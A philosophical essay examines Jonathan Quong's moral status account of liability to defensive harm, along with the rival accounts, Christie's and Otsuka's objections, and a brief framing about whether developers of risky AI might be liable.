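# Quong's moral status account of liability and whether building risky AI treats others as lacking rights

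## What does it mean to be liable to defensive harm?

In the ethics of self-defence, a person is liable to defensive harm when they have forfeited a right against that harm, so that imposing it to avert a threat would not wrong them. Philosophers have applied the idea mostly to attackers, soldiers and drivers, and they disagree about what makes someone liable. Jonathan Quong's *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020) ties liability to treating other people as though they lacked rights they in fact have. No published work seems to apply this account to people who build risky artificial intelligence (AI). It is worth applying to them because they too may endanger others while acting in good faith.

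### Rights, forfeiture and liability

A claim right puts someone else under a duty to its holder. For example, your right not to be killed puts everyone else under a duty not to kill you. Attackers start out with this right too, which is why self-defence needs explaining. In the Public Ethics Radio interview *Jon Quong on Self-Defense* (2012), Quong illustrated the usual explanation with Albert, who sets out to murder Betty for her inheritance. Quong said most people's immediate reaction is that Albert has forfeited his rights, meaning that he has lost them through his own conduct and Betty would not wrong him by harming him if she had to.

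Christie (2022), in *Mortal Mistakes*, quotes the formal definition from Quong's book. A is liable to a harm H at B's hands when A forfeits at least one of his claim rights against B's imposing H, and imposing H is part of defending some person from a wrongful threat. A therefore loses protection only against certain harms that serve this defensive purpose. Helen Frowe, writing in The Philosophers' Magazine, gives the example of a poisoner whose victim has already swallowed a lethal dose that has no antidote. Harming the poisoner can no longer save the victim, so on Frowe's view the poisoner is not liable to any defensive harm.

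Most philosophers describe liability as forfeiting a right against being harmed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), Kai Draper argues instead that an attacker never had a right against being killed in the circumstances of the attack. On both views, the defender does not wrong the attacker.

Being liable to defensive harm is different from deserving punishment. McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, argues that if a person deserves death, there is a reason to kill them even when nobody has to die, but there is no such reason if they are merely liable. Quong likewise gives desert no role in justifying self-defence. Once Albert has dropped his knife and surrendered, the courts may still punish him, but Betty no longer has anything to defend herself against.

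The definition of liability has to leave out blame. A good excuse can cancel blame, but one of the main differences between the rival theories is whether it also cancels liability.

In law, "liable" can also mean having to pay damages. Steel, in *Defensive and Remedial Liability*, argues that the moral grounds for defensive force and for enforced compensation are the same or very similar, but still distinguishes being liable to a burden from having a duty to pay. If a stranger lets you break their arm so that you can escape serious harm, gratitude may require you to offer them something afterwards, but nobody may force you to, because forced payment would not express gratitude. Conversely, McMahan thinks a faultless driver can be liable to defensive killing, but concedes that tort law (the law of civil wrongs) would not make the same driver pay for merely injuring a pedestrian.

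### What changes when someone is liable

Christie reports that Quong gives four reasons why it matters whether a person is liable. If Albert is liable, Betty does not wrong him by harming him, which makes the harm much easier to justify than harm to someone who has kept all their rights. Albert is not permitted to fight back, and third parties may harm him to protect Betty. Nobody owes Albert compensation for his injuries, either.

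Liability to defensive harm does not by itself make the harm permissible. Steel notes that harming someone can be impermissible even when it does not wrong them, and Frowe's second case in The Philosophers' Magazine is an example. A murderer chases his victim to the edge of a cliff. The victim has a gun, but he also has a parachute and is skilled at using it. Frowe thinks that shooting the murderer would not wrong him, since he has forfeited his right not to be killed, but would still be wrong because his death would be needless. Other philosophers agree that the victim should jump, but hold that the murderer keeps his right because killing him is unnecessary.

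Quong's four changes also may not always occur together. In *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights*, Clark (2025) considers people who only look dangerous, such as a bluffer with an unloaded gun, and distinguishes losing a right from losing its usual "perks", including the standing to complain or to claim compensation. On this view, the bluffer keeps the right but loses the perks. This difficulty doesn't arise for Albert, who really is trying to kill Betty.

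### Facts, evidence and beliefs

People often act on bad information, which makes the word "permissible" ambiguous. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose definitions appear in *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* (The Philosophers' Magazine), dealt with this by distinguishing several senses of "wrong", and the same distinctions apply to "permissible". An act is fact-relative permissible if it is permissible given all the facts, known or not. It is evidence-relative permissible if it would be permissible were the facts as the agent's available evidence indicates, and belief-relative permissible if it would be permissible were the facts as the agent believes them to be.

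Suppose a host serves soup to a guest with a severe nut allergy, and the guest falls ill. The packet lists no nuts, but the soup contains them because of a factory mistake. Serving it is permissible relative to the host's beliefs and evidence, but impermissible relative to the facts. Now suppose the packet clearly lists nuts, but the host assumes the soup is fine without reading it, and the guest again falls ill. Serving the soup is still permissible relative to the host's beliefs, but not relative to the host's evidence, because the host had the packet and could have read it.

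Theories of liability differ over the standpoint from which to judge an act. McMahan asks whether the act is objectively justified, that is, justified by the facts. On Christie's reading, Quong asks what the person's evidence supports, regardless of what the person believes.

### Other justifications, and two limits

Harming someone can be justified even if they are not liable to be harmed. A person has a lesser-evil justification for infringing someone's right when doing so prevents much greater harm to others. In the standard example, an engineer diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side-track, where it will kill one workman. Because the workman has not forfeited any rights, the harm prevented must be far greater than the harm done, and many philosophers think that victims in his position have a claim to compensation.

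An agent-relative prerogative is a permission to give one's own life extra weight, and it may allow self-defence even against someone who is not liable. Quong applies it to Robert Nozick's case of a person who is falling towards you and will crush you unless you vaporise them with a ray gun. The falling person has done nothing and so has forfeited no rights, yet Quong thinks you may fire. The falling person, being equally innocent, may fire back. In the Public Ethics Radio interview, Quong denied that the prerogative permits grabbing a bystander as a shield, since that would use the bystander's body as a means of survival.

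Even a liable person keeps some protection. Necessity requires the defender to use the least harmful means that will avert the threat. If breaking an attacker's arm would work as well as killing him, the defender must break the arm. Proportionality requires that the harm not be excessive for the good it achieves. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one woman is about to slap another, who can stop her only by killing her. Killing her would be disproportionate, so the second woman must accept the slap. The standard is much stricter for harm to bystanders, who have lost no rights. A defender may harm them only to achieve a considerably greater good.

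### The accounts Quong was answering

Judith Jarvis Thomson's causal account starts from what will happen to the victim. If a person will otherwise violate your right not to be killed, they have no right not to be killed by you, whether or not they are to blame or even acting. Nozick's falling person is therefore liable. Critics reply that by this reasoning a falling stone could violate rights too. A defender of Thomson can answer that only moral agents have duties, but Quong is unpersuaded. He told Public Ethics Radio that an unconscious person who has gone off a cliff can no more violate your rights than a boulder can.

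The moral responsibility account makes liability depend on a choice. In the version that Burri (2021) sets out in *Defensive Liability*, a person is liable if and only if they engage in a foreseeably risky activity that then threatens objectively unjustified harm, even if they are not at fault. In the test case, Conscientious Driver, a careful driver in a well-kept car loses control through a freak accident and is about to kill a pedestrian, who can save herself only by blowing up the car. McMahan holds the driver liable because he chose to drive for his own ends, knowing that this posed a tiny risk to others. McMahan admits that this is a slight difference between the driver and the pedestrian, but since the harm cannot be divided between them, he thinks it fair that the driver should bear all of it. He does not hold liable a man whose phone a villain has secretly wired to a bomb, because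 using a phone is not the kind of act that carries a risk to others.

Quong finds it bizarre to hold the driver liable, since he was doing something generally permitted, with due care, and then had bad luck. If the driver is liable, he may not resist, and a passer-by may take only the pedestrian's side. If he is not liable, both parties are innocent, and the pedestrian's permission to save herself has to come from her agent-relative prerogative.

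On the culpability account, only blameworthy threateners are liable. Ferzan (2012), in *Culpable Aggression*, states conditions under which force does not wrong an aggressor. Roughly, the aggressor must either intend to kill the defender or knowingly risk giving the defender that impression, and must have no justification or excuse. On this account, the careful driver is not liable, and neither is Resident in Mistaken Attacker. The authorities have warned Resident that an escaped serial killer is nearby and attacks on sight. When the killer's harmless identical twin, whose car has broken down, knocks at the door to ask for a phone, Resident lunges at him with a knife. Resident's mistake is reasonable, so Resident is not culpable. Quong thinks Resident is plainly liable anyway, because the twin has done nothing to lose his protection and Resident is about to stab him.

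Quong therefore wants Resident to be liable and the careful driver not to be, but none of the three accounts implies both verdicts. His moral status account is meant to imply both. It makes liability depend on whether a person's act is justifiable on the evidence only if a victim lacks a right that the victim in fact has.

### Three developers

In each of three simplified cases, a different AI developer trains and releases a powerful system that later threatens the lives of people who had no part in building it.

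- The Reassured Developer has tested the system carefully, and the evidence supports the conclusion that it is safe. The evidence turns out to be misleading.
- The Heedless Developer also believes that the system is safe, but has strong warnings to hand and ignores them.
- The Candid Developer admits that there is a serious risk and goes ahead anyway, on the ground that the benefits justify it.

These types are invented, so a verdict on one of them would not show that any actual person or company is liable. It certainly would not permit violence, because necessity and proportionality limit what anyone may do even to a person who is liable.

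None of the three is much like Albert. Many people who build advanced AI sincerely think that what they are doing is safe, or at least worth the danger. If liability required malice, their sincerity would exempt them, but Resident was fully sincere and still liable. Most of the people at risk have not agreed to the risk. Their consent would matter, because McMahan counts a harm as unjust only if the victim is not liable to it and has not consented to it. A patient who joins a drug trial has accepted the drug's known dangers, but someone who has never heard of the Candid Developer has not agreed to any such risk and still has the same right not to be killed.

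## What does Quong's account say, and how is it applied to a case?

The full statement of the moral status account is on page 38 of *The Morality of Defensive Force*, and Christie quotes it. A person, A, is liable to defensive harm for doing something when:

- (a) on A's evidence, the act is permissible only on the assumption that at least one other person, B, lacks some moral right;
- (b) B in fact has that right; and
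- (c) B therefore faces a threat, or an apparent threat, to her rights.

In brief, Quong holds that liability depends on whether you treat others "as if they lack rights against the harms that you might impose". Bowen and Goodrich (2025) quote this line from his book in *In Defense of No One*.

Quong's account predates the book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to his 2012 article *Liability to Defensive Harm*, and then to chapters 2 and 6 of the book. In the Public Ethics Radio interview, also from 2012, Quong said that he had at first been preoccupied with people who threaten others without doing anything, such as Nozick's falling person, but came to think that ordinary attackers called for an entirely different kind of justification. He was already contrasting careful drivers with reckless ones by asking whether they show other people the concern and respect they are due.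 The book turns this idea into conditions one can apply to a case. Quong (2023) replies to three critics in *The Morality of Defensive Force: Replies to Christie, Hecht, and Parry*.

### What the conditions mean

Applying condition (a) requires deciding which act to assess. In Conscientious Driver, the act is setting off in the car, since the driver does not choose to skid. But the same trip might be described as "driving carefully" or as "risking strangers' lives to see a film". Quong's interviewer, Christian Barry, pointed out that a person's conduct can look permissible under some descriptions and not under others. Quong agreed, and said that finding the right description would be very difficult.

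The account assesses permissibility relative to the evidence available to A, which depends partly on who A is. Quong imagines Albert about to press a button on his phone. An expert with an advanced degree in electronics could see that somebody may have turned the phone into a detonator. Albert has no such degree, so Quong thinks the risk is not foreseeable to him. An AI developer reading the safety tests of their own system is more like the electronics expert than Albert.

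The word "only" in condition (a) separates justifications that depend on the victim lacking a right from those that don't. Betty's justification for harming the Albert who wants her inheritance depends on his having lost his right. The engineer who kills the workman by diverting the trolley does not meet condition (a), and neither does someone who vaporises the falling person to survive, because both can admit that their victims have every right not to be killed.

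The right must be one that people normally have. According to Christie, Quong works out which rights people have by asking what they can reasonably demand of each other. They can demand that other people's behaviour meet certain standards, which anyone could in principle check, but not that other people have particular attitudes or intentions.

Quong's account also requires that somebody's right be at stake. Bowen and Goodrich think this requirement makes his account too restrictive, along with Thomson's and others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their alternative, on which a threatener can be liable for an act that is impermissible all things considered, even if it would not wrong anyone. Someone about to harm an animal might then be liable even if animals have no rights against harm.

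Condition (b) depends on the facts rather than the evidence. If the man at Resident's door really were the killer and about to attack, he would have forfeited his right not to be stabbed. Resident would then not be liable, even though his evidence would be the same. Two people can therefore do the same thing on the same evidence, with only one of them being liable. Quong concedes that his account allows this sort of bad moral luck, but does not find it a compelling objection.

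In his formal statement, Quong uses "when" rather than "if and only if". Read strictly, this means that anyone who meets the three conditions is liable, but people who don't meet them might still be liable for some other reason. Three pages later, he writes that we make ourselves liable "when, and only when" we act as if others lack rights against harm. He needs this stricter wording to show that the careful driver is not liable, although the weaker wording is enough to show that Resident is.

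The word "only" also opens the account to more objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Clark's 2026 objection that the account is too narrow, because mistakes about whether an act endangers anyone can also make a person liable.

### Whose assumption?

Quong does not specify whose assumption he means in condition (a). Christie shows that it can't be A's, though that is the obvious reading, because A's assumption makes no difference to whether A's evidence permits the act. If A assumes without evidence that B has lost a right, A's evidence does not permit the act. If A does have evidence that B has lost the right, that evidence permits the act even if A assumes nothing. Likewise, you can't acquire an evidence-relative permission to take someone's pencil just by assuming that they have no right to it.

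Christie therefore rewrites the condition so that whether the act is permissible depends on *evidence* that B lacks a right. The correction seems right and fits what Quong says elsewhere. Just before his formal statement, for example, Quong describes acts that are permissible only because the evidence gives us reason to believe that someone has lost their standing to press claims against us.

But the corrected wording fits the simplest cases badly. When Albert sets out to murder Betty for her inheritance, he has no evidence that she has lost any rights, and his act is not permissible on his evidence. Quong handles ordinary attackers with a conditional, so Albert is liable because his act would not be evidence-relative permissible unless Betty lacked rights against it. Condition (a) therefore has to cover both acts that are permissible because of evidence that the victim lacks rights and acts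 that only such evidence could have made permissible. Christie doubts that Quong's conditional holds for every negligent or malicious agent.

### Running the test

On page 93, Quong explains how to find out whether a defender's justification depends on the target's being liable. One must hold the other facts of the case constant and "only eliminate the evidence that supports the assumption of liability". Together with the three conditions, this gives a procedure:

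1. Identify the act, and list what the agent's available evidence supports about its risks and benefits, the alternatives, and the conduct of the people it may harm.
2. Ask whether the act is permissible on that evidence. If it isn't, ask whether it could have been permissible only if the victims lacked rights, and if so go to step 4.
3. If the act is permissible, remove the evidence that a victim lacks a right, and nothing else. If the act is still permissible, the agent is not liable.
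4. Otherwise, turn to the facts. The agent is liable if the victim really has the right and faces a threat, or an apparent threat, to it.

In Mistaken Attacker, Resident lunges with a knife at a man on the doorstep. Resident's evidence is that a serial killer is hiding nearby and attacks anyone he meets, and that this man looks just like him. Quong holds that the lunge is permissible on that evidence. Without the evidence that the man has forfeited his right not to be stabbed, Resident would see only a stranger knocking at the door on a stormy night, and stabbing him would be impermissible. The permissibility of the lunge therefore depends on evidence that the man lacks a right. In fact, he is the killer's harmless twin and only wants to use the phone. He still has the right, and Resident's knife threatens it, so Resident is liable.

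The third step faces a difficulty because the warning is Resident's evidence both that the man is dangerous and that he is responsible for being dangerous. If only the evidence of responsibility were removed, Resident would seem to face someone who, like the falling person, was about to kill him through no fault of their own, and the agent-relative prerogative would allow him to strike. Resident's lunge would still be permissible, and he would not be liable.

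Quong answers that Resident has no reason to believe he faces a threatener who is not responsible, and so has no agent-relative justification. On this view, one may remove evidence but not replace it with a different story. That seems reasonable, but the instruction to remove "only" the evidence of liability is not enough by itself to determine how to divide a warning that supports both conclusions.

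In one of Quong's two variations on the case, Resident has the same evidence as before but believes, without justification, that someone has drugged the man at the door and that the man is not responsible for what he is about to do. If that were true, Resident would have a prerogative to defend himself. Quong still holds Resident liable, because his evidence indicates that the man is a fully responsible killer.

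In the other variation, the evidence itself suggests that the man is drugged and not responsible. The lunge is again permissible on Resident's evidence, but this time the prerogative justifies it. Resident has no evidence that the man has forfeited anything, so there is nothing to remove at the third step. The lunge therefore remains permissible, and Quong grants that Resident is not liable.

Christie points out that the facts and Resident's beliefs are the same in both variations. Only the evidence differs, so the evidence must settle whether Resident is liable. This is awkward for the twin, who is equally innocent and equally endangered in both variations, and may defend himself in both. But where the evidence suggests a drugged man, Resident has forfeited nothing, so a passer-by cannot cite Resident's liability as a reason to side with the twin. The twin loses that support because of misleading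 information he may never have heard.

In Conscientious Driver, the driver's evidence is that the car is in good order and that even a careful journey carries a tiny risk of killing someone. Quong holds that driving on this evidence is permissible because the risks are tiny and everyone benefits from the practice. None of the evidence suggests that a pedestrian has forfeited a right, so there is nothing to remove, and driving is still permissible at the third step. The driver is therefore not liable. In the Public Ethics Radio interview, Quong said that people who drive prudently do not treat anyone as having less than full moral rights. He did not extend this to a driver who speeds to get to a film, because that driver imposes unjustifiable risks.

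The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Quong as holding that nobody has a right that others refrain from prudent driving. One might object that careful driving is permissible only for this reason, so the driver also relies on the pedestrian's lacking a right. But the driver is not mistaken about the pedestrian's rights, so condition (b) fails. Resident, by contrast, relies on misleading evidence that one particular man has lost a right that people normally have. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference supports opposite verdicts.

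On McMahan's moral responsibility account, both men are liable. Quong agrees that a person is liable only if he is responsible for a threat, but adds that he must also have made a particular kind of mistake about someone's rights.

### Liability for a bluff

The threats in these cases are real, but condition (c) also covers apparent threats. In Albert's Bluff, Albert wants to scare Betty, so he points a gun he knows is unloaded at her head and says he is going to blow her brains out. Betty believes him, pulls out her own gun and kills him. Albert never intended to harm Betty, and her life was never in danger, yet Quong thinks he was liable. People have a moral right not to be threatened in this way, and Albert had no evidence that Betty had lost it.

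It is less clear why Albert should be liable to be *killed*. Frightening someone is a much smaller wrong than killing them, so if Albert were liable only for the fright, Betty's response would be grossly disproportionate. Quong answers that when Betty has to decide, her evidence might be just what it would be if Albert meant to murder her, and Albert himself has given her sufficient reason to believe that he does. Quong therefore thinks the same considerations make Albert liable whether or not he intends to murder her. Clark counts bluffers with unloaded guns among the hard cases for standard theories of forfeiture.

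Christie argues that Quong's account faces a problem when we view a case from the defender's position. Suppose the twin knows that his brother has escaped and that the authorities have warned people nearby, but knocks on Resident's door anyway. In this case, which Christie calls Evil Twin's Bluff, the twin is liable, just as Albert was. The innocent twin is not liable, but Resident cannot tell the two apart. A supporter of Quong can distinguish them by their evidence, since only the evil twin is in a position to know how his visit will look, but Resident has no way of finding out what evidence his visitor has.

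Christie makes the same point with the phone example. Suppose Betty knows that if Albert presses the button, he will set off a bomb and kill an innocent person, and that she can stop him only by killing him. Albert's liability depends on whether the risk is foreseeable to him, and that depends on whether he has studied electronics. If Betty doesn't know him, she can't tell whether he is liable.

These cases weaken one of Quong's reasons for ignoring beliefs and intentions, which was that people should not need access to other minds to judge whether someone is threatening their rights. An attacker's evidence can be just as hard to discover, and it may depend on what the attacker already knows. Christie admits that a victim can't always tell whether an attacker is culpable either, so the objection only removes an advantage of Quong's account over the culpability account. But he adds that uncertainty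 is more dangerous for defenders on Quong's view, because a defender who makes a reasonable mistake about someone's liability becomes liable, which would not happen on the culpability account.

### Why an honest mistake could cost someone their rights

By stipulation, Resident has done nothing blameworthy, so Quong has to explain why Resident should lose any protection. He argues that everyone is entitled to equal concern and respect, and that someone who acts as if another person lacks ordinary moral rights does not give that person what they are due. Quong considers this grave even when the evidence supports the act. He describes people who act this way as going out on a "moral limb". If they turn out to be mistaken, he thinks it only reasonable that they, and not the innocent person they threaten, should be liable to bear the harm.

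Quong also says such people gamble with the moral rights of others. Resident in effect bets that the man at the door has lost his right not to be stabbed. Quong thinks it makes no sense to blame Resident for this, but that it does make sense to say he may forfeit some of his own rights by taking the risk. If the comparison works, it helps explain why luck can affect liability, since we generally think it fair for gamblers to bear their losses.

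Christie argues that it does not work. Someone who gambles with your money without your consent is clearly blameworthy, so it is odd to say that we can't blame people who gamble with your rights, which matter much more. The gambler also loses nothing of their own if the bet fails, which is part of what makes gambling with other people's money objectionable.

Christie suspects that Quong has confused the stake with what the bet is about. Resident is betting on whether the man at the door has a right. His stake would have to be his own right not to be harmed. But saying that he has staked this right just means that he will lose it if he is wrong, which is what Quong needs to justify. Also, it is fair to make gamblers pay largely because they were free not to play, whereas Resident thinks he is about to die. He could be sure of never making this mistake only by never using defensive force, and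 then he or people he would otherwise have protected could die.

A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy strengthens this last objection. Suppose the twin's brother is a notorious child-killer, and a parent's evidence is that the man at the door will murder her child unless she uses force. Plausibly, she is then *required* to defend her child. It seems unfair to say that she gambled away her rights by doing what she had to do given her evidence, though Quong disagrees.

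Christie's objections to the gambling comparison seem to merit an answer, but Quong may need the comparison less than defenders of the moral responsibility account do. They often argue that fairness requires people to bear the burdens of their own risky choices. Quong rejects that argument and, according to the encyclopedia, grounds liability simply in the failure to respect other people's rights. He could drop the comparison and keep the claim about respect. But that claim would then have to support the account alone, and it is not obvious that Resident disrespects the twin, since he might well have let the man use the phone if he had known who he was.

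Clark also argues in a 2026 article, according to the encyclopedia's summary, that the most plausible reading of treating someone "as if" they lack rights supports Thomson's causal account. A possible reason is that anyone about to kill an innocent person, whether the careful driver or Resident, is doing something that would be permissible, given the facts, only if that person lacked a right against it. Quong avoids this conclusion by judging the act on the evidence, but he then has to explain why the evidence should determine how A treats B when the facts determine what rights B has.

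Much therefore depends on how confident we are that Resident is liable. Quong finds it clear that he is, but Christie thinks the details of the case may be misleading us. A person who has heard that a killer attacks on sight would normally lock the door. Resident opens it and, without warning, lunges at a man who has shown no weapon. That looks rash even though Quong stipulates that it is justified, and people who judge Resident liable may be reacting to the apparent rashness.

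In another of Quong's examples, Duped Soldiers, someone convincingly tricks a group of soldiers into attacking civilians they believe are terrorists. Quong finds it obvious that peacekeepers who know the truth should stop the attack, even if they have to kill significantly more soldiers than the number of civilians they save. Christie replies that people may just think it worse to harm civilians than soldiers, and that peacekeepers usually have a special duty to protect civilians.

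Even so, Duped Soldiers is better evidence for Quong than Mistaken Attacker is. The twin's permission to defend himself doesn't show that Resident is liable, because an agent-relative prerogative could explain it. The peacekeepers are not defending their own lives, so such a prerogative can't explain their permission. A fairer test would involve a passer-by with no special duties who can save either Resident or the twin. Christie doubts that, without the distracting details, people's intuitions about third parties are as clear as those about self-defence.

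Quong also uses a case of duress to argue that liability does not require blame. Terrorists kidnap Albert's son and threaten to torture and kill him unless Albert kills ten innocent government officials. Quong thinks that even if we could not blame Albert for going ahead, it would be very counterintuitive to deny that he is liable. Christie answers that Albert may be blameworthy. People who would have done the same may be in no position to blame him, but that doesn't make him blameless, and criminal law does not usually accept duress as a defence to murder. This reply helps much less with Resident, who does not believe he is doing anything wrong.

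Burri (2025), in *Respect for Rights and Liability to Defensive Harm*, also bases liability on disrespect for rights, but differs on what respect requires. On this view, our rights protect us against objectively defined harm, but the duties they give other people are entirely subjective and concern how someone ought to deliberate and act given the limits of what they can know. A person who fulfils these duties respects our rights even if harm results. If Resident has weighed his evidence as he should, he would seem to have respected the twin's rights and so not to be liable. That would avoid calling a blameless mistake disrespectful, but it would also give up the verdict that led Quong to his account.

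## Can the account hold the mistaken attacker liable but not the careful driver?

Quong can hold Resident liable but not the careful driver only if their victims have different rights. He thinks the twin has a right that Resident not stab him, but that the pedestrian has no right that the driver stay at home. These claims rest on a theory about which rights against harm people have. The philosopher Michael Otsuka accepts that theory for the sake of argument, and concludes that under it Resident is no more liable than the driver.

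### Rights as reasonable demands

In a 2015 symposium, *The morality of defensive harm*, Quong and Frowe took opposite sides on how evidence affects our rights. Quong's paper, *Rights Against Harm*, attacks the fact-relative view. On that view, whether B infringes A's right not to be harmed depends on what will in fact happen if B acts, not on B's knowledge or evidence. Quong thinks our rights depend instead on what we can reasonably demand of other people.

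Quong's book discusses a case called Day's End, in which B flips a light switch and sets off an explosion that badly burns A. B could not have foreseen the explosion. On the fact-relative view, B has infringed A's right. Quong asks what A would have had to demand of B beforehand. B can't tell the one dangerous switch from all the harmless ones, so B could be sure of not burning A only by never turning on a light. A can't reasonably demand that, because any particular flick of a switch has only a tiny chance of hurting anyone. A therefore had no right that B leave the switch alone, even though the burns are severe.

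But if B had smelled gas in the hallway, A could reasonably demand that B leave the light off for the evening, because the danger would be serious and the burden on B small.

Quong writes that what others can reasonably demand of a person depends on factors including the importance of the activities affected, the burdens involved, the options available and the relative harms that others might suffer. Careful driving does well by these standards because people rely on it a great deal, giving it up would burden them heavily, and it very rarely kills anyone.

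Quong also thinks that rights against risks and rights against harms go together. If the pedestrian has no right against the driver exposing her to a tiny risk of death, she doesn't gain a right against the death itself when she is about to die. Frowe disagrees because she thinks that people who take risks for their own ends should bear the consequences.

An advantage of Quong's theory is that it treats the light switch and the car alike. McMahan has to distinguish such cases, because he holds the careful driver liable but not the man whose phone a villain has secretly wired to a bomb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this looks like a difference of degree, since someone could have rigged your phone, though that is less likely than your car skidding. Burri has suggested that the foreseeably risky activities are the ones that come with duties of care. That would help McMahan,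 since we expect drivers to maintain their brakes but don't expect people to check their phones for bombs.

In the symposium, Frowe argued that Quong was wrong to make A's rights depend on B's evidence. She thinks some of his awkward cases stop being a problem if the right not to be harmed is narrower in scope than it first appears. If Day's End is one of them, one could deny that B infringed A's right without adopting Quong's theory. Frowe also thinks people may defend themselves against someone who, like Resident, is justified in harming them by the evidence but not by the facts.

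### Having a right and losing it

Quong distinguishes whether people have a claim against a certain type of act in the first place from whether a particular person has since waived, transferred or forfeited that claim. He uses this distinction to argue that even if evidence shapes our rights, Resident's evidence need not shape the twin's rights.

Reasonable demands settle only whether you have a right in the first place. For example, Quong asks whether you can reasonably demand that nobody on a busy city street speak above a whisper. You can't, so you have no right to silence there, and there is nothing for you to waive or forfeit. But if you do have a right, whether you have lost it depends on what you have actually done, not on anyone's evidence about it.

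People in general can demand that others not stab them, so the twin starts out with that right. He has only knocked on a door since then, so he still has the right when Resident lunges. Quong thinks that people can't demand that others give up careful driving, so the pedestrian never had a right against it, regardless of what she has done.

Quong's main reason for the split is that it gives right-holders "a more effective degree of control over the right". This has some appeal. Suppose a forger sends a removal firm a convincing letter in your name, asking it to take your piano to the dump. The firm checks the letter with all reasonable care and takes the piano. It could rule out this mistake only by refusing all such work, much as B could rule out burning anyone only by sitting in the dark. But the piano was still yours. You never agreed to part with it, and it would be odd if someone could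 take away your right to it by forging your signature.

### Otsuka's objection

Otsuka defends the moral responsibility account and holds both Resident and the driver liable. His objection doesn't rely on that account, however. He argues from Quong's own theory of rights, although he doubts that the theory is correct:

1. People have a right that others refrain from an act only if they can reasonably demand it.
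2. On Resident's evidence, a murderer will kill him unless he strikes first.
3. It is unreasonable to demand that anyone in this predicament hold back.
4. So nobody in the twin's circumstances has a right that Resident hold back.
5. Resident therefore threatens no right of the twin's, and is not liable.

Quong is committed to the first step, and the second is part of the case. He also accepts that the lunge is permissible in the evidence-relative sense and that Resident has a "full epistemic excuse". He must therefore reject the third step or the inference from it to the fourth.

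Quong can't resist the third step by pointing out that the twin is harmless and that Resident would therefore have lost nothing by holding back. He denies that facts unknown to the agent determine what others can reasonably demand, which is why A has no right against B in Day's End. If we have to judge B by what B could know about the light switch, it seems that we also have to judge Resident by what he could know about his visitor.

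Burri also thinks Quong is wrong about what we can reasonably demand of someone like Resident. A demand to stop might be reasonable if the person making it could clear up the misunderstanding, for instance by shouting that this is the wrong brother. But Quong's view implies that the demand would be reasonable even from someone who knew no more than Resident did. Imagine a neighbour who has heard the same warning and sees the same face at the door. It is hard to see how she could reasonably insist that Resident put down the knife and let the man kill him.

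Otsuka grants that the twin has done nothing to forfeit a right against defensive attack, and he uses this in his argument. On Quong's view, a person can't lose the right just by innocently giving everyone overwhelming evidence that he is a killer about to attack. The right would therefore remain in force exactly when respecting it seems to mean letting oneself be murdered. Otsuka thinks this burden would be so unreasonable that we should never have supposed the right existed in those circumstances. His conclusion resembles Draper's claim that an attacker never had a right against being killed during the attack, except that here the person without the right is innocent.

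Otsuka also argues from the size of the risk. Quong writes that many everyday acts carry risks so small that others can't reasonably demand we refrain from them, and that these acts contravene nobody's rights. But someone who uses defensive force conscientiously, and only when the evidence justifies it, also poses only a very small risk to the innocent, considered in advance. By Quong's reasoning, innocent people would have no right against such a person either.

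This argument is weaker. A careful driver poses a tiny risk to each pedestrian, whereas Resident is very likely to injure the man at the door. Only the man's innocence is improbable. Quong's defence of driving also relies on the harm being a side effect, but Resident intends to stab the man. Neither point addresses Otsuka's main argument, which concerns what Resident would seem to lose by holding back.

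Quong also appeals to the intuition that Resident would surely have no standing to complain if the twin had to break Resident's arms to stay alive. Otsuka agrees, but says the same about the driver, who couldn't complain if the pedestrian had to break his arm to save her life. In both cases, the injury is a much lesser evil than a death, so inflicting it would be justified even if neither man were liable.

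### Control over rights and control over lives

Quong discusses this criticism in the book and replied to both critics in *The Morality of Defensive Force: Replies to Otsuka, Frowe, Fabre, and Burri* (2022). The book's answer relies on the distinction between having a right and losing it. Resident's evidence concerns what the man at the door has done, and so whether he has forfeited a right that everyone starts out with. The demands it would be reasonable to make of Resident do not affect whether the man has forfeited that right.

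Otsuka accepts that it has no bearing on whether the twin has *lost* a right. His argument is about whether the twin had the right to begin with, which Quong himself says depends on what it is reasonable to demand.

Much depends on how we describe each act. "Driving carefully" includes the driver's precautions and evidence. If we described the same conduct as "running over a pedestrian", people would plainly have a right against it. "Stabbing a visitor" leaves out Resident's evidence. If we described that act as "stabbing a man who, on all the evidence, is about to murder you", it would be much less obvious that people can demand that nobody do it. So Quong has to explain why the description of the driver's act should include the driver's evidence when the description of Resident's act leaves his out.

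Quong could say that the description may include evidence about risks, burdens and alternatives, but not evidence that the victim has waived or forfeited a right. This would separate the two cases as he wants. The restriction isn't arbitrary if people need control over whether they keep their rights.

Otsuka responds to this appeal to control by asking why the twin couldn't lose his right by knocking on Resident's door while looking just like a dangerous killer. Presumably Quong would answer that the twin would then have too little control over the right. But Otsuka thinks we ultimately care about control over our *lives*, which is reduced both when we can easily lose our rights against defensive force and when we have fewer such rights in the first place. Whether the twin lost the right or never had it, a man with a knife controls whether he lives. Otsuka therefore thinks that Quong can't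 appeal to control to explain how we lose rights but leave it out when explaining which rights we have.

This seems right. A had no control over what happened in Day's End, and Quong did not take that as a reason to give A a right against it. Control may still matter more in one place than in the other, but Quong needs a further argument to show that it does.

However, Otsuka's argument seems to prove too much. In Duped Soldiers, the soldiers have excellent evidence that they are about to shell a camp where terrorists are planning a major attack. If it is unreasonable to demand that they hold their fire, then by the same reasoning the villagers never had a right that they do so. You would have no right to the piano either. These results are hard to believe, and they suggest that the theory of reasonable demands is at fault rather than Quong's verdict on Resident. Otsuka could welcome that,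 since he doubts the theory anyway. But Quong needs the theory to explain why the careful driver is not liable, so he can't give it up without finding another explanation.

Some philosophers find it less strange that a reasonable mistake would violate nobody's rights. Bolinger (2021), in *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, argues that some mistaken acts of self-defence do not violate the apparent aggressor's rights. On this view, everyone is entitled to a fair distribution of the risk of suffering unjust harm, and a social norm about signalling specifies what people therefore owe each other. Bolinger proposes moral constraints on the form this norm can take.

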